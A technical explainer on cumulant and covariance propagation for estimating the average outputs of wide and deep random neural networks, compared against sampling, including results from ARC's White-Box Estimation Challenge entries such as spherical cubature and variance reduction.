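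The variance of a single run is 0.129, so averaging n runs gives an expected squared error of 0.129/n. The covariance estimate misses by 0.048, so its squared error is 0.0023. Sampling would need about 0.129/0.0023 ≈ 56 runs to be as accurate.

| Information used | Estimate | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 4 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 6 |
| Also the first term of the covariance series | 0.246 | 28 |
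| Also the rest of the covariance series | 0.227 | 56 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of u | 0.206 | 165 |
| Exact value | 0.178 | – |

Covariance propagation overestimates the output because u is far from normal. It is zero 35% of the time, because h₁ and h₂ are both zero when z₁ and z₂ are both negative. It is positive only 32% of the time, while a normal variable with the same variance is positive half the time. The fourth cumulant of u is 0.221, and including it in the expansion of the last ReLU reduces the estimate by 0.020, which is less than half of the error. The rest comes from higher-order cumulants.

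Two neurons are too few for their weighted sum to be approximately normal. To see the effect of width, replace u with the sum of m independent copies of h₁ − h₂, divided by √m. The variance stays at 0.322, so the covariance estimate stays at 0.227. But the fourth cumulant of the sum is m × 0.221/m² = 0.221/m, and the higher cumulants shrink even faster. With 100 copies, the covariance estimate is only about 0.0002 too high, and sampling would need between two and three million runs to match it. Neurons in a real random network share inputs, so they are not independent, but the squared error of covariance propagation still shrinks like 1/n².

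Several rows of the table correspond to earlier methods that Wu and colleagues credit as precursors. This work goes back at least to Frey and Hinton's formulas of 1999. Gast and Roth (2018) developed formulas for carrying means and variances through a network without the covariances, which give 0.329 in the table. Wright and colleagues (2024) derived the covariance series, which gives 0.227. Fischer and colleagues (2022) explained how to carry higher cumulants through a network with Hermite expansions, but they implemented and analysed only the version with covariances. Much of this work aimed to follow an uncertain input through a network rather than compete with sampling.

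### Making the error shrink with width

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits its overall algorithm to the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which introduced cumulant propagation for circuits. But a direct implementation that drops all cumulants above some order K does not match sampling, even in very wide networks. Wu and colleagues had to correct two errors that do not shrink as width grows.

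One error arises when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, and at that correlation the first term of the covariance series is inaccurate. For a standard normal input, it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, so it misses 27% of the variance at any width. The first term is more accurate for two different neurons because their correlation is smaller. In the first layer of a random network of width 256, that correlation is typically about 1/16, and the first term gives 98% of the covariance of their outputs. This share is even higher in wider networks.

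Wu and colleagues solve this by treating the square of the ReLU, and its higher powers, as activation functions with their own Hermite expansions. The variance of a neuron's output h_i is E[h_i²] − E[h_i]², and both averages have exact formulas when z_i is normal. A third-order cumulant with a repeated neuron becomes

κ(h_i, h_i, h_j) = κ(h_i², h_j) − 2·E[h_i]·κ(h_i, h_j).

On the right-hand side, both cumulants with more than one argument now involve two different neurons, so their series converge quickly in a wide network. Cumulants of powers, such as κ(h_i², h_j), are called power cumulants.

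The second problem arises when K is odd. For a random network, a typical joint cumulant of r different neurons has size about n^((1−r)/2), which is 1/√n for covariances, 1/n at third order and 1/n^1.5 at fourth order. But a fourth-order cumulant in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ(z_i, z_i, z_j, z_j), has size about 1/n. This is as large as a typical third-order cumulant, so an algorithm with K = 3 cannot ignore it.

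The algorithm does not need to track all of these fourth-order cumulants separately. The next weight matrix has independent normal entries and therefore no preferred direction, so to leading order only the cumulants' total matters. This total, the sum of κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_j) over all i and j, is a single number called the full trace. For K = 1 the corresponding number is the sum of the neurons' variances, so the algorithm carries forward the means and one average variance, which gives 0.329 for the two-neuron example. Without power cumulants and the extra trace, the squared error would stay roughly constant as the network got wider, which Wu and colleagues confirmed experimentally.

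*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) also estimates the cumulants of random networks in powers of 1/n, but over random weights instead of random inputs.

Wu and colleagues also developed two optional changes to the basic algorithm. One of them, the augmented version, keeps more of the next order of cumulants. For K = 3, it keeps the sum of κ(h_i, h_j, h_k, h_k) over k for every pair i and j, instead of only the full trace. This takes some extra computation and reduces the error by a constant factor, but the error does not shrink faster with width.

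The factorised version gives exactly the same estimate as the basic one but stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly. For K = 3, one can see why this is possible from the expansion itself. If the inputs to a ReLU are Gaussian with covariances C, the third-order cumulant of three different outputs is approximately a sum of terms like

a₂(i) · a₁(j) · a₁(k) · C_ij · C_ik.

Multiplying such terms by the next weight matrix gives sums of products of entries from n-by-n matrices. The algorithm can store and update those matrices instead of a table with n³ entries, which reduces the number of operations from about n⁴ to about n³. In general, the factorised version is faster by a factor of about n when K is 3 or more.

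The saving from factorising depends on depth, because each layer adds terms that later layers have to process. For K = 3, width n and depth L, the largest term in the number of operations is (7/3)n⁴L for the basic version and 30n³L² for the factorised version. Based on these terms alone, factorising saves compute when the width is at least 13 times the depth, which at width 256 means up to about 20 hidden layers.

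### What the theorems guarantee

For a network of fixed depth, the squared error and approximate cost depend on the width n as follows:

| Highest order K | Squared error | Cost, basic version | Cost, factorised version | Cost of sampling with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The basic version takes n times less compute than sampling in every row. But K has to be a whole number, so the advantage is smaller for errors between the rows, which the guarantee also has to cover. For example, if we need a squared error slightly below 1/n³, K = 3 is not accurate enough, and the basic version with K = 4 takes about n⁵ compute, the same as sampling.

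Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about random MLPs with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, in the limit as the width goes to infinity. In both, ε is the target error, which may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The first theorem states that the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²), averaged over the random weights, in time

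O(n²/ε²).

This matches sampling, which needs 1/ε² runs at a cost of about n² each. The second theorem states that if ε² is at most a constant multiple of 1/n², the factorised version takes only

O(n/ε²),

which beats sampling by a factor of n. The condition on ε rules out rougher estimates, for which K is only 1 or 2 and there is nothing to factorise.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Wu and colleagues first bound the sizes of the true cumulants, then use these bounds to show that the errors in the estimated cumulants stay small from one layer to the next.

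The theorems do not cover ReLU networks, since the ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend them to more general activation functions, and most of their experiments use the ReLU. A more important limitation is that the constants hidden by the O can depend on the depth and on K. The theorems therefore guarantee that the algorithm eventually beats sampling as a network of fixed depth gets wider, but not that it does so at any particular width, such as 256. They also leave open what happens when the width is fixed and ε goes to zero. That would require higher and higher orders of cumulants, which do not necessarily get smaller in a narrow network.

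The guarantee holds only on average over random weights. The Alignment Research Center expects that some higher-order cumulants can become much more important in trained networks, so the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track.

### Why depth is a problem

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalised MSE is at most

c_K · (L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c_K depends only on K. They base this on a heuristic analysis of how errors accumulate. If the conjecture is right, what matters is the ratio of depth to width. A network with 4 hidden layers and width 256 has a ratio of 1/64, while one with 32 hidden layers and the same width has a ratio of 1/8. For K = 3, the bound on the error is 8³ = 512 times larger for the deeper network.

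Cumulant propagation becomes slower and less accurate as networks get deeper. Sampling also slows down, taking about 8 times as long for a network with 8 times as many layers, but its accuracy for a given number of runs is the same at any depth.

Increasing K does not always improve the bound. Going up one order multiplies the computation by about n in most cases, and multiplies the bound by L/n times the ratio of successive constants c_K. If the constants grow quickly enough, an extra order makes the bound worse in a deep or narrow network. If depth grows in proportion to width, the bound for any given K stays the same as the network grows. Wu and colleagues believe that some other algorithm could avoid sampling without losing accuracy as depth increases, but they have not found one. The Alignment Research Center's public contest focuses on deep networks. One entry, Cipo's *Separate-Universe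 Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, modifies how the algorithm simplifies its summary after each layer.

### Deduction and projection

Cumulant propagation is what Gabriel Wu calls a deduction-projection estimator. Such an estimator breaks a long calculation into steps. In each step, it calculates the next state exactly (deduction), then replaces the result with something simpler (projection). Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate states would usually become too complicated to handle.

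In covariance propagation, the state is a Gaussian distribution over the neurons in a layer. Applying a ReLU makes the distribution non-Gaussian, and the projection replaces it with the closest Gaussian. Wu measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The closest Gaussian by this measure is the one with the same means and covariances. This description fits less well at higher orders, because keeping a limited set of cumulants doesn't amount to choosing the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, and because in practice the algorithm combines the two steps by never computing the terms it would discard.

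Some versions use numerical methods that look a little like sampling. The exact covariance of two ReLU outputs generally involves a two-dimensional integral that has no closed formula but can be evaluated numerically. For activation functions other than the ReLU, Wu and colleagues estimate one-dimensional integrals from the function's values at 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic. Gabriel Wu argues that such methods are harmless in one or two dimensions because they can cover essentially the whole space instead of generalising to unexamined parts of it.

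The Alignment Research Center first used this approach to match sampling on a simpler problem, the intersection of random half-spaces. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point x has a non-negative dot product with all of them, or equivalently that k neurons in the first layer of a random network are all active. For each vector, take a function of x that is 1 if the dot product is non-negative and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product of these k functions. The algorithm multiplies in one function at a time, each time replacing the product with its best polynomial approximation of degree d, where d is the largest whole number with n^d ≤ 1/ε². If d = 0, each function halves the estimate, giving 2^(−k), as if the k conditions were independent. Higher degrees correct for the angles between the vectors. Fitting the polynomials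 by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, but using Hermite polynomials reduces the running time to O(k·log²(1/ε)/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same idea to other averages of products. Its projection step uses the known distribution of the remaining factors to keep the parts of the current product that are likely to matter most once those factors are multiplied in. The resulting algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and on counting the solutions of random logical formulas with three variables per clause. They still do worse than sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which sums the product of the chosen entries over all ways to choose one entry from each row and column.

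## Results on wide random networks

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide, shallow random networks, in some cases by a factor of about 1,000, but loses on networks that are too deep or too narrow. Their theorems guarantee an advantage only at some unspecified large width.

They tested the basic, augmented, factorised and factorised augmented versions of the algorithm on ReLU networks, with K from 1 to 4, widths from 4 to 256, and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each configuration, they averaged the squared error over all the output neurons of five random networks. That is 1,280 outputs at width 256 but only 20 at width 4, so the averages for the narrowest networks are less reliable. They used the same networks at every depth, stopping after different numbers of layers.

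Each network's reference value comes from about 17 billion sampled runs and itself has a variance-normalised MSE of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the experiments could not measure smaller errors.

An estimator that is better by a factor of 1,000 has an MSE 1,000 times smaller than sampling's at the same compute, and sampling would need 1,000 times the compute to reach the same MSE.

### Results by depth

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the two factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. In terms of typical error, with enough compute for 10,000 runs, sampling misses the true average by about 1% of the standard deviation of a single run, while an estimator 1,000 times better misses by about 0.03%.

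With 4 hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100. The Alignment Research Center reports that its best versions outperformed sampling at this depth over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, the factorised versions did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

According to the paper's cost formulas for the factorised version, going from K = 3 to K = 4 at width 256 takes about 200 times as much compute, so the MSE has to fall by a factor of about 200 to keep pace with sampling. If the constants stay the same, the conjectured error bound falls by a factor of 128 for 2 hidden layers but only 32 for 8.

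Wu and colleagues also tested how the error depends on depth. At width 256, the MSE of the basic version grew roughly like L^K in the deeper networks, as they had conjectured. Doubling the number of layers L therefore makes the error about 8 times larger for K = 3 and 16 times larger for K = 4.

A smaller part of cumulant propagation's loss of advantage comes from sampling getting easier with depth. In a wide random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. The calculated variance of a single run is about 1.0 with 2 hidden layers, 0.64 with 4 and 0.33 with 8, so the absolute error of sampling with a given number of runs shrinks with depth. But the variance falls by only a factor of three between 2 and 8 layers, much less than the advantage that cumulant propagation loses.

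ARC acknowledged when announcing its public contest that its methods "break down as the depth grows." *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) found that, on networks with 32 hidden layers of width 256, ARC's code with K = 2 had about 39 times the error of Henry's sampling method.

### Results by width

In networks with 4 hidden layers, the measured MSE closely followed the predicted 1/n^K once the network was wide enough. For K = 3, doubling the width made the MSE about 8 times smaller.

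In narrow networks the algorithms did badly, especially with many layers, and a higher K could make the estimates worse. In some of these cases the variance-normalised MSE exceeded 10, over ten times worse than running the network on one random input. This is unsurprising given the conjectured bound. With 12 hidden layers and width 16, L/n is 0.75, so each extra order reduces (L/n)^K by only a quarter, and a modest increase in the constant c_K would outweigh that.

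Wu and colleagues also compared sampling with a version of the algorithm that lacks power cumulants and the extra trace for odd K. Without these, the algorithm's MSE does not shrink with width, and at width 256 this version was no longer competitive with sampling.

The failure is easiest to see for K = 1, where the stripped-down version assumes that the input to every neuron has variance 1. In the first layer the variance is about 2, because each neuron sums n inputs of variance 1, each multiplied by a weight of variance 2/n. The stripped-down version therefore underestimates the average output of each first-layer ReLU by about 29%, at any width. In a network with one hidden layer, this mistake alone would make the estimate only about as accurate as Monte Carlo with 25 samples, while the complete algorithm is exact.

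According to the Alignment Research Center, it discovered these refinements only after it made outperforming sampling the goal of its research.

### Better sampling and other activation functions

Plain Monte Carlo is a weak baseline if a simple change to the sampling would remove most of cumulant propagation's advantage. If a better sampling method, such as quasi-Monte Carlo, needed only a tenth as many samples, cumulant propagation would still be ahead by a factor of around 100 with 2 hidden layers, but a tenfold advantage over plain sampling with 4 hidden layers would disappear.

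The results do not seem to be specific to the ReLU. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison at width 256 with GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Both gave results qualitatively similar to those for the ReLU.

Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of the input to a tanh network without added constants reverses the sign of its output. The average output is then exactly zero for any weights. To make the task meaningful, Wu and colleagues added a random constant, called a bias, to the input of each neuron after the first hidden layer. The algorithm handles a bias by adding it to the estimated mean.

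### Operations that the FLOP count leaves out

The reported number of FLOPs is smaller than the number the code performs. The cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the same in whatever order one lists X, Y and Z, so a full table of third-order cumulants stores most values six times. The code works with full tables anyway. Wu and colleagues adjusted the counts to what a program would need if it calculated each distinct value only once. For wide networks, the adjusted count is the following share of the actual work:

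| Order of the cumulants | Multiplying by a weight matrix | Operations on single entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/18 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 5/32 | 1/24 |

Wu and colleagues justify the adjustment by pointing out that the repeated work comes from their proof-of-concept code, not the algorithm. They also ignored published methods that might save more compute, to keep the comparison fair and simple. The adjustment seems reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it means nobody has run the program whose compute use the paper reports.

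The adjustment favours the basic version most, because that version stores every cumulant up to order K in full. At fourth order, it reduces the computation in the matrix step by a factor of 6.4. Under the general guarantee, the basic version only matches sampling, so a factor this large could decide whether it beats sampling at a particular width. The adjustment matters less for the factorised version with K = 3, which never builds a full table of third-order cumulants.

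Some outside evidence comes from 504aldo, a contestant in ARC's public contest, whose *Everything we tried* describes a factorised estimator with K = 3 for random networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers. These networks have the same ratio of depth to width as a network with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, so the conjectured error bound is also the same. The contest's FLOP counter does not lower its count for symmetry.

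The published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the compute the contest allowed, according to its own formula. 504aldo first found a way to calculate the same estimates with less compute, which by his figures was about 50 times better than plain sampling at matched compute. He then added an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants and compressed the calculation further, which raised this to about 200 times. The contest's server graded the estimator, but the figure for sampling is 504aldo's own and nobody has reviewed the write-up. Still, the result suggests that the advantage extends to networks four times as wide as those in the paper and does not depend on the adjusted counts.

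### Time on real hardware

Wu and colleagues also timed their code on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Cumulant propagation still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers at width 256, but it generally did worse in wall-clock time than in FLOPs, and the Alignment Research Center says it often lost. Sampling may therefore be the faster way to estimate a random network's average output today, even where propagation needs fewer FLOPs.

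Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between running time and FLOP count to their implementation. Their code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which it performs inefficiently in Python, and it repeats work because of the full tables. They expect a better implementation to bring the running time much closer to the FLOP count, especially for wide networks.

I̶t̶ is hard to tell how much of the gap better code would close.

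They argue that FLOPs are a fair measure because almost all of them in both methods come from matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform efficiently. In an appendix, however, they note that cumulant propagation uses a large portion of its FLOPs for operations on single entries. In their formula for the augmented version with K = 4, for example, multiplying the fourth-order cumulants by the weight matrices accounts for only about a tenth of the total at width 256. They regard the compute used by these other operations as a practical weakness of using Hermite expansions and believe that future work can correct it.

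Neither measure includes memory use. With K = 4 and width 256, a full table of fourth-order cumulants takes up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Sampling can process one input at a time and keep only a running total.

None of this counts against the matching sampling principle itself, which allows the estimator to be slower than sampling by a constant factor.

### Proofs, inputs and weights

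The theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, for which the series that gives the cumulants after the activation has finitely many terms. For ReLU the series is infinite, so extending the proofs to ReLU, as Wu and colleagues expect to do, would also require showing that the discarded terms stay small.

The ReLU errors shrank at the predicted rate across the tested widths, so this gap mainly affects the claim that the advantage continues at every larger width. For ReLU networks, that claim rests on extrapolation.

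The restriction to Gaussian inputs limits the result's uses. Cumulant propagation starts from the exact means and covariances of the inputs, which nobody has for photographs or text. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples as a key open challenge. One could estimate the cumulants from a dataset, as Fischer and colleagues did for images of handwritten digits. But the output estimate would then include the dataset's sampling error, and it would rely partly on generalising from examples, which ARC's working rule forbids.

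The Alignment Research Center chose to start with random networks because every network is random before training. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, which the center expects to be much harder.

By that standard, the base case is still incomplete, because nobody has shown how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when width is fixed and the required error goes to zero. More efficient code would not solve either problem, because in both cases the approximation no longer improves fast enough.

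## Deep random networks: the White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks, starting with 8 hidden layers and moving on to depths at which ARC's own methods break down. The White-Box Estimation Challenge is named after methods that use a network's weights, but contestants could also use black-box methods, which only observe its outputs. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

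By the end of the first full round, however, the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

### The task and the score

The warm-up used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes and uses networks of the same width with 32 hidden layers. An entry receives the weights of one network and must return the average value of each of the 256 neurons after the last ReLU.

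One run of such a network takes 32 × 256² multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 4.2 million FLOPs. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network is enough for about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd used about a billion runs per network to estimate the values it treats as true.

AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* defines the score for each network as

adjusted error = MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute used and B is the budget. C includes a charge for running time that the FLOP counter misses. The raw error is the MSE before this adjustment. If an entry goes over budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

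At 32 layers, a single run's output has a variance of only about 0.04, because the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with depth. Averaging N runs therefore gives a raw error of about 0.04/N, which is 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ at the full budget. AIcrowd's grader measured 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Using half the budget doubles the raw error and halves the multiplier, so the adjusted error stays the same. Below a tenth of the budget, the multiplier stops falling, so using less worsens the score.

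Nearly all the evidence about the entries comes from contestants' own write-ups. Most of these have had no independent review, and language models wrote much of the code and text. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* is the fullest overview. It is by jamesrahenry (2026), a contestant who also used a language model to digest the write-ups. The census updates his earlier forum post of the same title.

The write-ups give reasons for caution. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, which Claude wrote with a contestant, describes how the two misread a table and believed for some time that their analytic estimator was beating sampling. When they ran plain sampling through the official scorer, it beat their estimator by a factor of 4.4.

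### Covariance propagation at its own cost

Covariance propagation needs two multiplications of 256-by-256 matrices per layer, which takes about as much computation as 512 runs of the network, or 0.8% of the budget. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, measured a raw error of 591 × 10⁻⁷ for a version of it. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a raw error of 837 × 10⁻⁷ for AIcrowd's example code. Plain sampling with 512 runs has an expected error of about 790 × 10⁻⁷, so the two methods are roughly equally accurate with this much computation.

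jamesrahenry found the same tie in a direct comparison. At width 256 and depth 32, the median ratio of the analytic error to the sampling error was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. He repeated the comparison for five widths and seven depths. The analytic method won at every width with 12 layers. The depth at which sampling overtook it was below 24 layers at width 64, about 32 at width 256, and at least 48 at width 1,024.

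These depths fit the conjecture of Wu and colleagues that the error of covariance propagation grows like (L/n)². Sampling with 2n runs has a variance-normalised error of 1/(2n), so the two errors are equal at a depth proportional to √n. If this crossover is at 32 layers for width 256, it should be at about 16 for width 64 and 64 for width 1,024.

At the full budget, however, sampling can use all 65,000 runs and reach a raw error about 100 times lower than that of covariance propagation, which uses only 1% of the budget and cannot use the rest. The official score narrows the gap to about ten times, because it reduces the error of methods that use less compute, but never to less than a tenth of the raw error. The graded adjusted error is 66 × 10⁻⁷ for the example code and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling.

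Sampling is therefore the better choice for winning the contest. For the matching sampling principle, the tie at 512 runs counts in favour of covariance propagation, but the principle also requires an estimator to match sampling at tighter tolerances.

### Why errors build up over 32 layers

Suppose each estimated mean entering a layer has a small error. Multiplying by the weight matrix doubles the mean square of these errors, as it does for the neurons' values. The ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by the probability that the neuron is active.

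In the first few layers, that probability is near one half for most neurons, so their squared errors shrink by about a factor of four, more than cancelling the doubling. Deep in the network, most neurons are active either for nearly every input or for almost none. The active half pass on their errors in full and the other half pass on nothing, which returns the mean squared error to its value before the doubling.

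*A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the contestant hyojun_kwon measured this effect and found that an error made in a middle layer is still present at layer 32, and that every layer adds its own error. Another contestant, trim_qewas, attributed 84% of the final error to this accumulation.

Nearly all of the error comes from the estimated means. The error was 14 × 10⁻⁷ when a contestant used the true means with estimated variances, and 707 × 10⁻⁷ with the true variances and estimated means. About 97.5% of the error arises in only about 66 neurons, whose average input is within two standard deviations of zero, where the ReLU has its corner.

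Pepper tested how much of the error comes from accumulation across layers by giving a related version of his estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. Its raw error fell from about 160 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which would beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same compute by a factor of 4.7. So means and covariances contain enough information for a good estimate, but nobody knows how to calculate them accurately enough at this depth.

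*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* tested three more accurate formulas for the covariance of two ReLU outputs, including the exact one for Gaussian inputs. None improved the final estimate, and the exact formula was the worst. The errors in the original method probably partly cancel, so correcting one exposes another. In a similar experiment, trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones, which made the answer 8.5 times worse.

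A much cruder correction works better. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that multiplying the covariance estimates of the final averages by 0.992 cuts the MSE by a factor of about three, which matches full third-order cumulant propagation with one five-hundredth of the compute. Three contestants found nearly the same constant, but nobody has derived it.

With fitted corrections like this one, the analytic method would clearly beat plain sampling at a compute budget of 512 runs. jamesrahenry puts the further improvement at 5 to 10 times. But contestants found the constant 0.992 by comparing estimates with sampled averages from other random networks, so this success depends partly on generalising from samples. Deriving the constant from the equations would remove that objection.

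### Higher orders

The natural way to use more compute is to track higher-order cumulants, but this is also where the depth of the Phase 1 networks causes the most difficulty. Pepper calculated that carrying the full table of third-order cumulants through 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole compute budget, depending on how efficiently the table's symmetry was used.

Going to K = 3 would also improve accuracy less in deep networks than in shallow ones. In hyojun_kwon's tests of the organisers' code, it improved accuracy by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where the calculation was also unstable. Other contestants' figures imply a factor of about three to five at depth 32, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is small for the extra computation in all of these measurements. With K = 4, the code ran out of memory on a 61.5-gigabyte machine at depth 16 and on a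 122-gigabyte machine at depth 32.

*A technique census of Phase 1* reports that estimators whose final step is a calculation from means and variances do not get below an error of 8.6 to 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, however much compute they use. It does not make clear whether this is raw or adjusted error, but plain sampling at the full budget has a lower error in either case.

Pepper tried to avoid the full computation for K = 3 by keeping only the third-order cumulants κ(a, a, b), in which one neuron appears twice. These fit in a 256-by-256 table. He then trained a neural network on 499,000 random networks to correct the means and cumulants as they pass through the layers. The estimator never runs the network it is given, and its graded raw error was 150 × 10⁻⁷, about a quarter of covariance propagation's.

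After the round closed, Pepper discovered that the learned component that used the most compute, 61% of the total, made no difference to the estimates. Without it, the estimator would use as many FLOPs as about 2,100 runs, and plain sampling with that many runs has an error of about 190 × 10⁻⁷. The analytic method would then narrowly beat sampling, but it would narrowly lose if running time were counted instead of FLOPs. Neither comparison includes training.

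The most interesting attempt at higher orders is the estimator by Cipo of Team Puffi, which compresses the fourth-order cumulants. It keeps at most four patterns instead of the full table. Each pattern describes how the covariances between neurons shift together, and the estimator combines them to rebuild the fourth-order cumulants at every layer. The algebra comes from cosmology, where the average density of a large region affects the statistics of everything inside it.

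On 30 fresh networks, Cipo's final error was 77% lower than that of the factorised algorithm with K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, using about 1/200 of the compute of K = 4. These figures come from jamesrahenry, who also reports that switching off the new component raised the error from 27 × 10⁻⁷ to 77 × 10⁻⁷. Cipo's error also grew more slowly with depth L, as L^2.2, compared with L^2.7 for K = 3 and L^4.1 for K = 4.

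This is good evidence that the way an algorithm simplifies its summary can matter more than the order at which it stops. The graded entry was still less accurate than plain sampling. It had a raw error of 27 × 10⁻⁷ using 62% of the budget, while sampling with the same share of the budget has an error of about 10 × 10⁻⁷. Cubature was about eight times more accurate than Cipo's estimator on the same 30 networks.

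As a network gets deeper, more of the variation in its neurons lies along a few directions. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that ARC was exploring how to use more compute on those directions and less on the rest. ARC also said that adding higher orders eventually makes the estimates diverge, but that it did not expect this to be an obstacle at width 256.

### Making each run count for more

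Contestants who sampled could improve on independent random inputs with well-known methods of variance reduction. The simplest is antithetic pairing, which runs the network on both x and −x. For a first-layer neuron with a standard normal input z, the average of the two outputs is

(ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z))/2 = |z|/2,

which has a variance of 0.091. The average of two independent runs has a variance of 0.170, so pairing nearly halves the error in the first layer. The gain fades with depth, and *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* measured only a factor of 1.33 at the end of the network. Another contestant measured 1.05 or less.

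The same entry also adjusted its samples so that their covariance matrix was exactly the identity, as it is for the true input distribution. This adjustment took almost no compute. With 5,000 runs, the raw error fell from 117 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling to 88 × 10⁻⁷ with pairing and 42 × 10⁻⁷ with both changes. With 10,000 runs, the entry's graded adjusted error was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, less than half that of plain sampling.

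Team SOX used the weights to reduce the computation in each run. A quick analytic pass estimates the mean and standard deviation of every neuron's input. If the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, the neuron is almost always off and the program can skip it. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the ReLU almost always leaves the input unchanged and the program can treat the neuron as linear. Only the remaining neurons need the full computation.

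This entry had a raw error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Many later entries copied the idea, but removing too many neurons can increase the error. The contestant ely2sh ran 1,024 trial inputs and dropped neurons that fired fewer than a set number of times. Raising that number from 8 to 16 doubled the raw error, because the neurons that rarely fired had a disproportionate effect on the output.

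### Cubature with 66,048 fixed inputs

Several of the best published entries used cubature, which replaces random inputs with a fixed list of 66,048 inputs, the same for every network. The method relies on ReLU networks without added constants being homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output.

The length and direction of a normally distributed input are independent, so the average output is the average length of an input (about 15.98 in 256 dimensions) times the average output over all directions. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) starts from the same split, which leaves only the average over a sphere to estimate.

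A small example on a circle shows how one can choose the directions. Over the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the average of x² is 1/2, which is also the true average over the circle. But the average of x⁴ over these points is 1/2, while the true average is 3/8. At each of the four diagonal points, 45 degrees from the first four, x⁴ is 1/4, so adding them makes the average over all eight points exactly 3/8.

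The first four points come from one pair of perpendicular axes and the last four from another. Each axis in one pair makes the same angle with both axes in the other pair. In 256 dimensions, a set of perpendicular axes has 256 members, and a construction based on the Kerdock code, an object from coding theory, gives 129 such sets. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees. Taking both directions along every axis gives

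129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions.

skye_nygaard's *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* explains that the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over these directions is exactly equal to its average over the sphere. Since every direction comes with its opposite, terms of odd degree cancel automatically. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so some error remains, but a large part of the variation that random sampling would leave to chance averages out exactly.

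The estimator then runs the network on all 66,048 inputs, takes the mean and rescales it. Without some savings in arithmetic, this would use almost the entire budget. Because the directions have a regular structure, a fast transform like the one used in signal processing can replace the first matrix multiplication. For the later layers, skye_nygaard used the Strassen–Winograd method, which computes matrix products with fewer multiplications than the usual procedure.

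In a test on 100 networks, Strassen–Winograd reduced the compute from 99% of the budget to 64% and left the raw error at 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so the adjusted error fell from 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.46 × 10⁻⁷. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a raw error of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted error of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the official test networks, and describes the adjusted error as 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. Part of that gain comes from the faster arithmetic, which random sampling could also use. With the same number of runs, the well-chosen directions are about 2.5 times better than independent random inputs.

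The table compares several methods with plain sampling that uses the same amount of compute. All errors are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the last column is calculated from a variance of 0.0405 per run.

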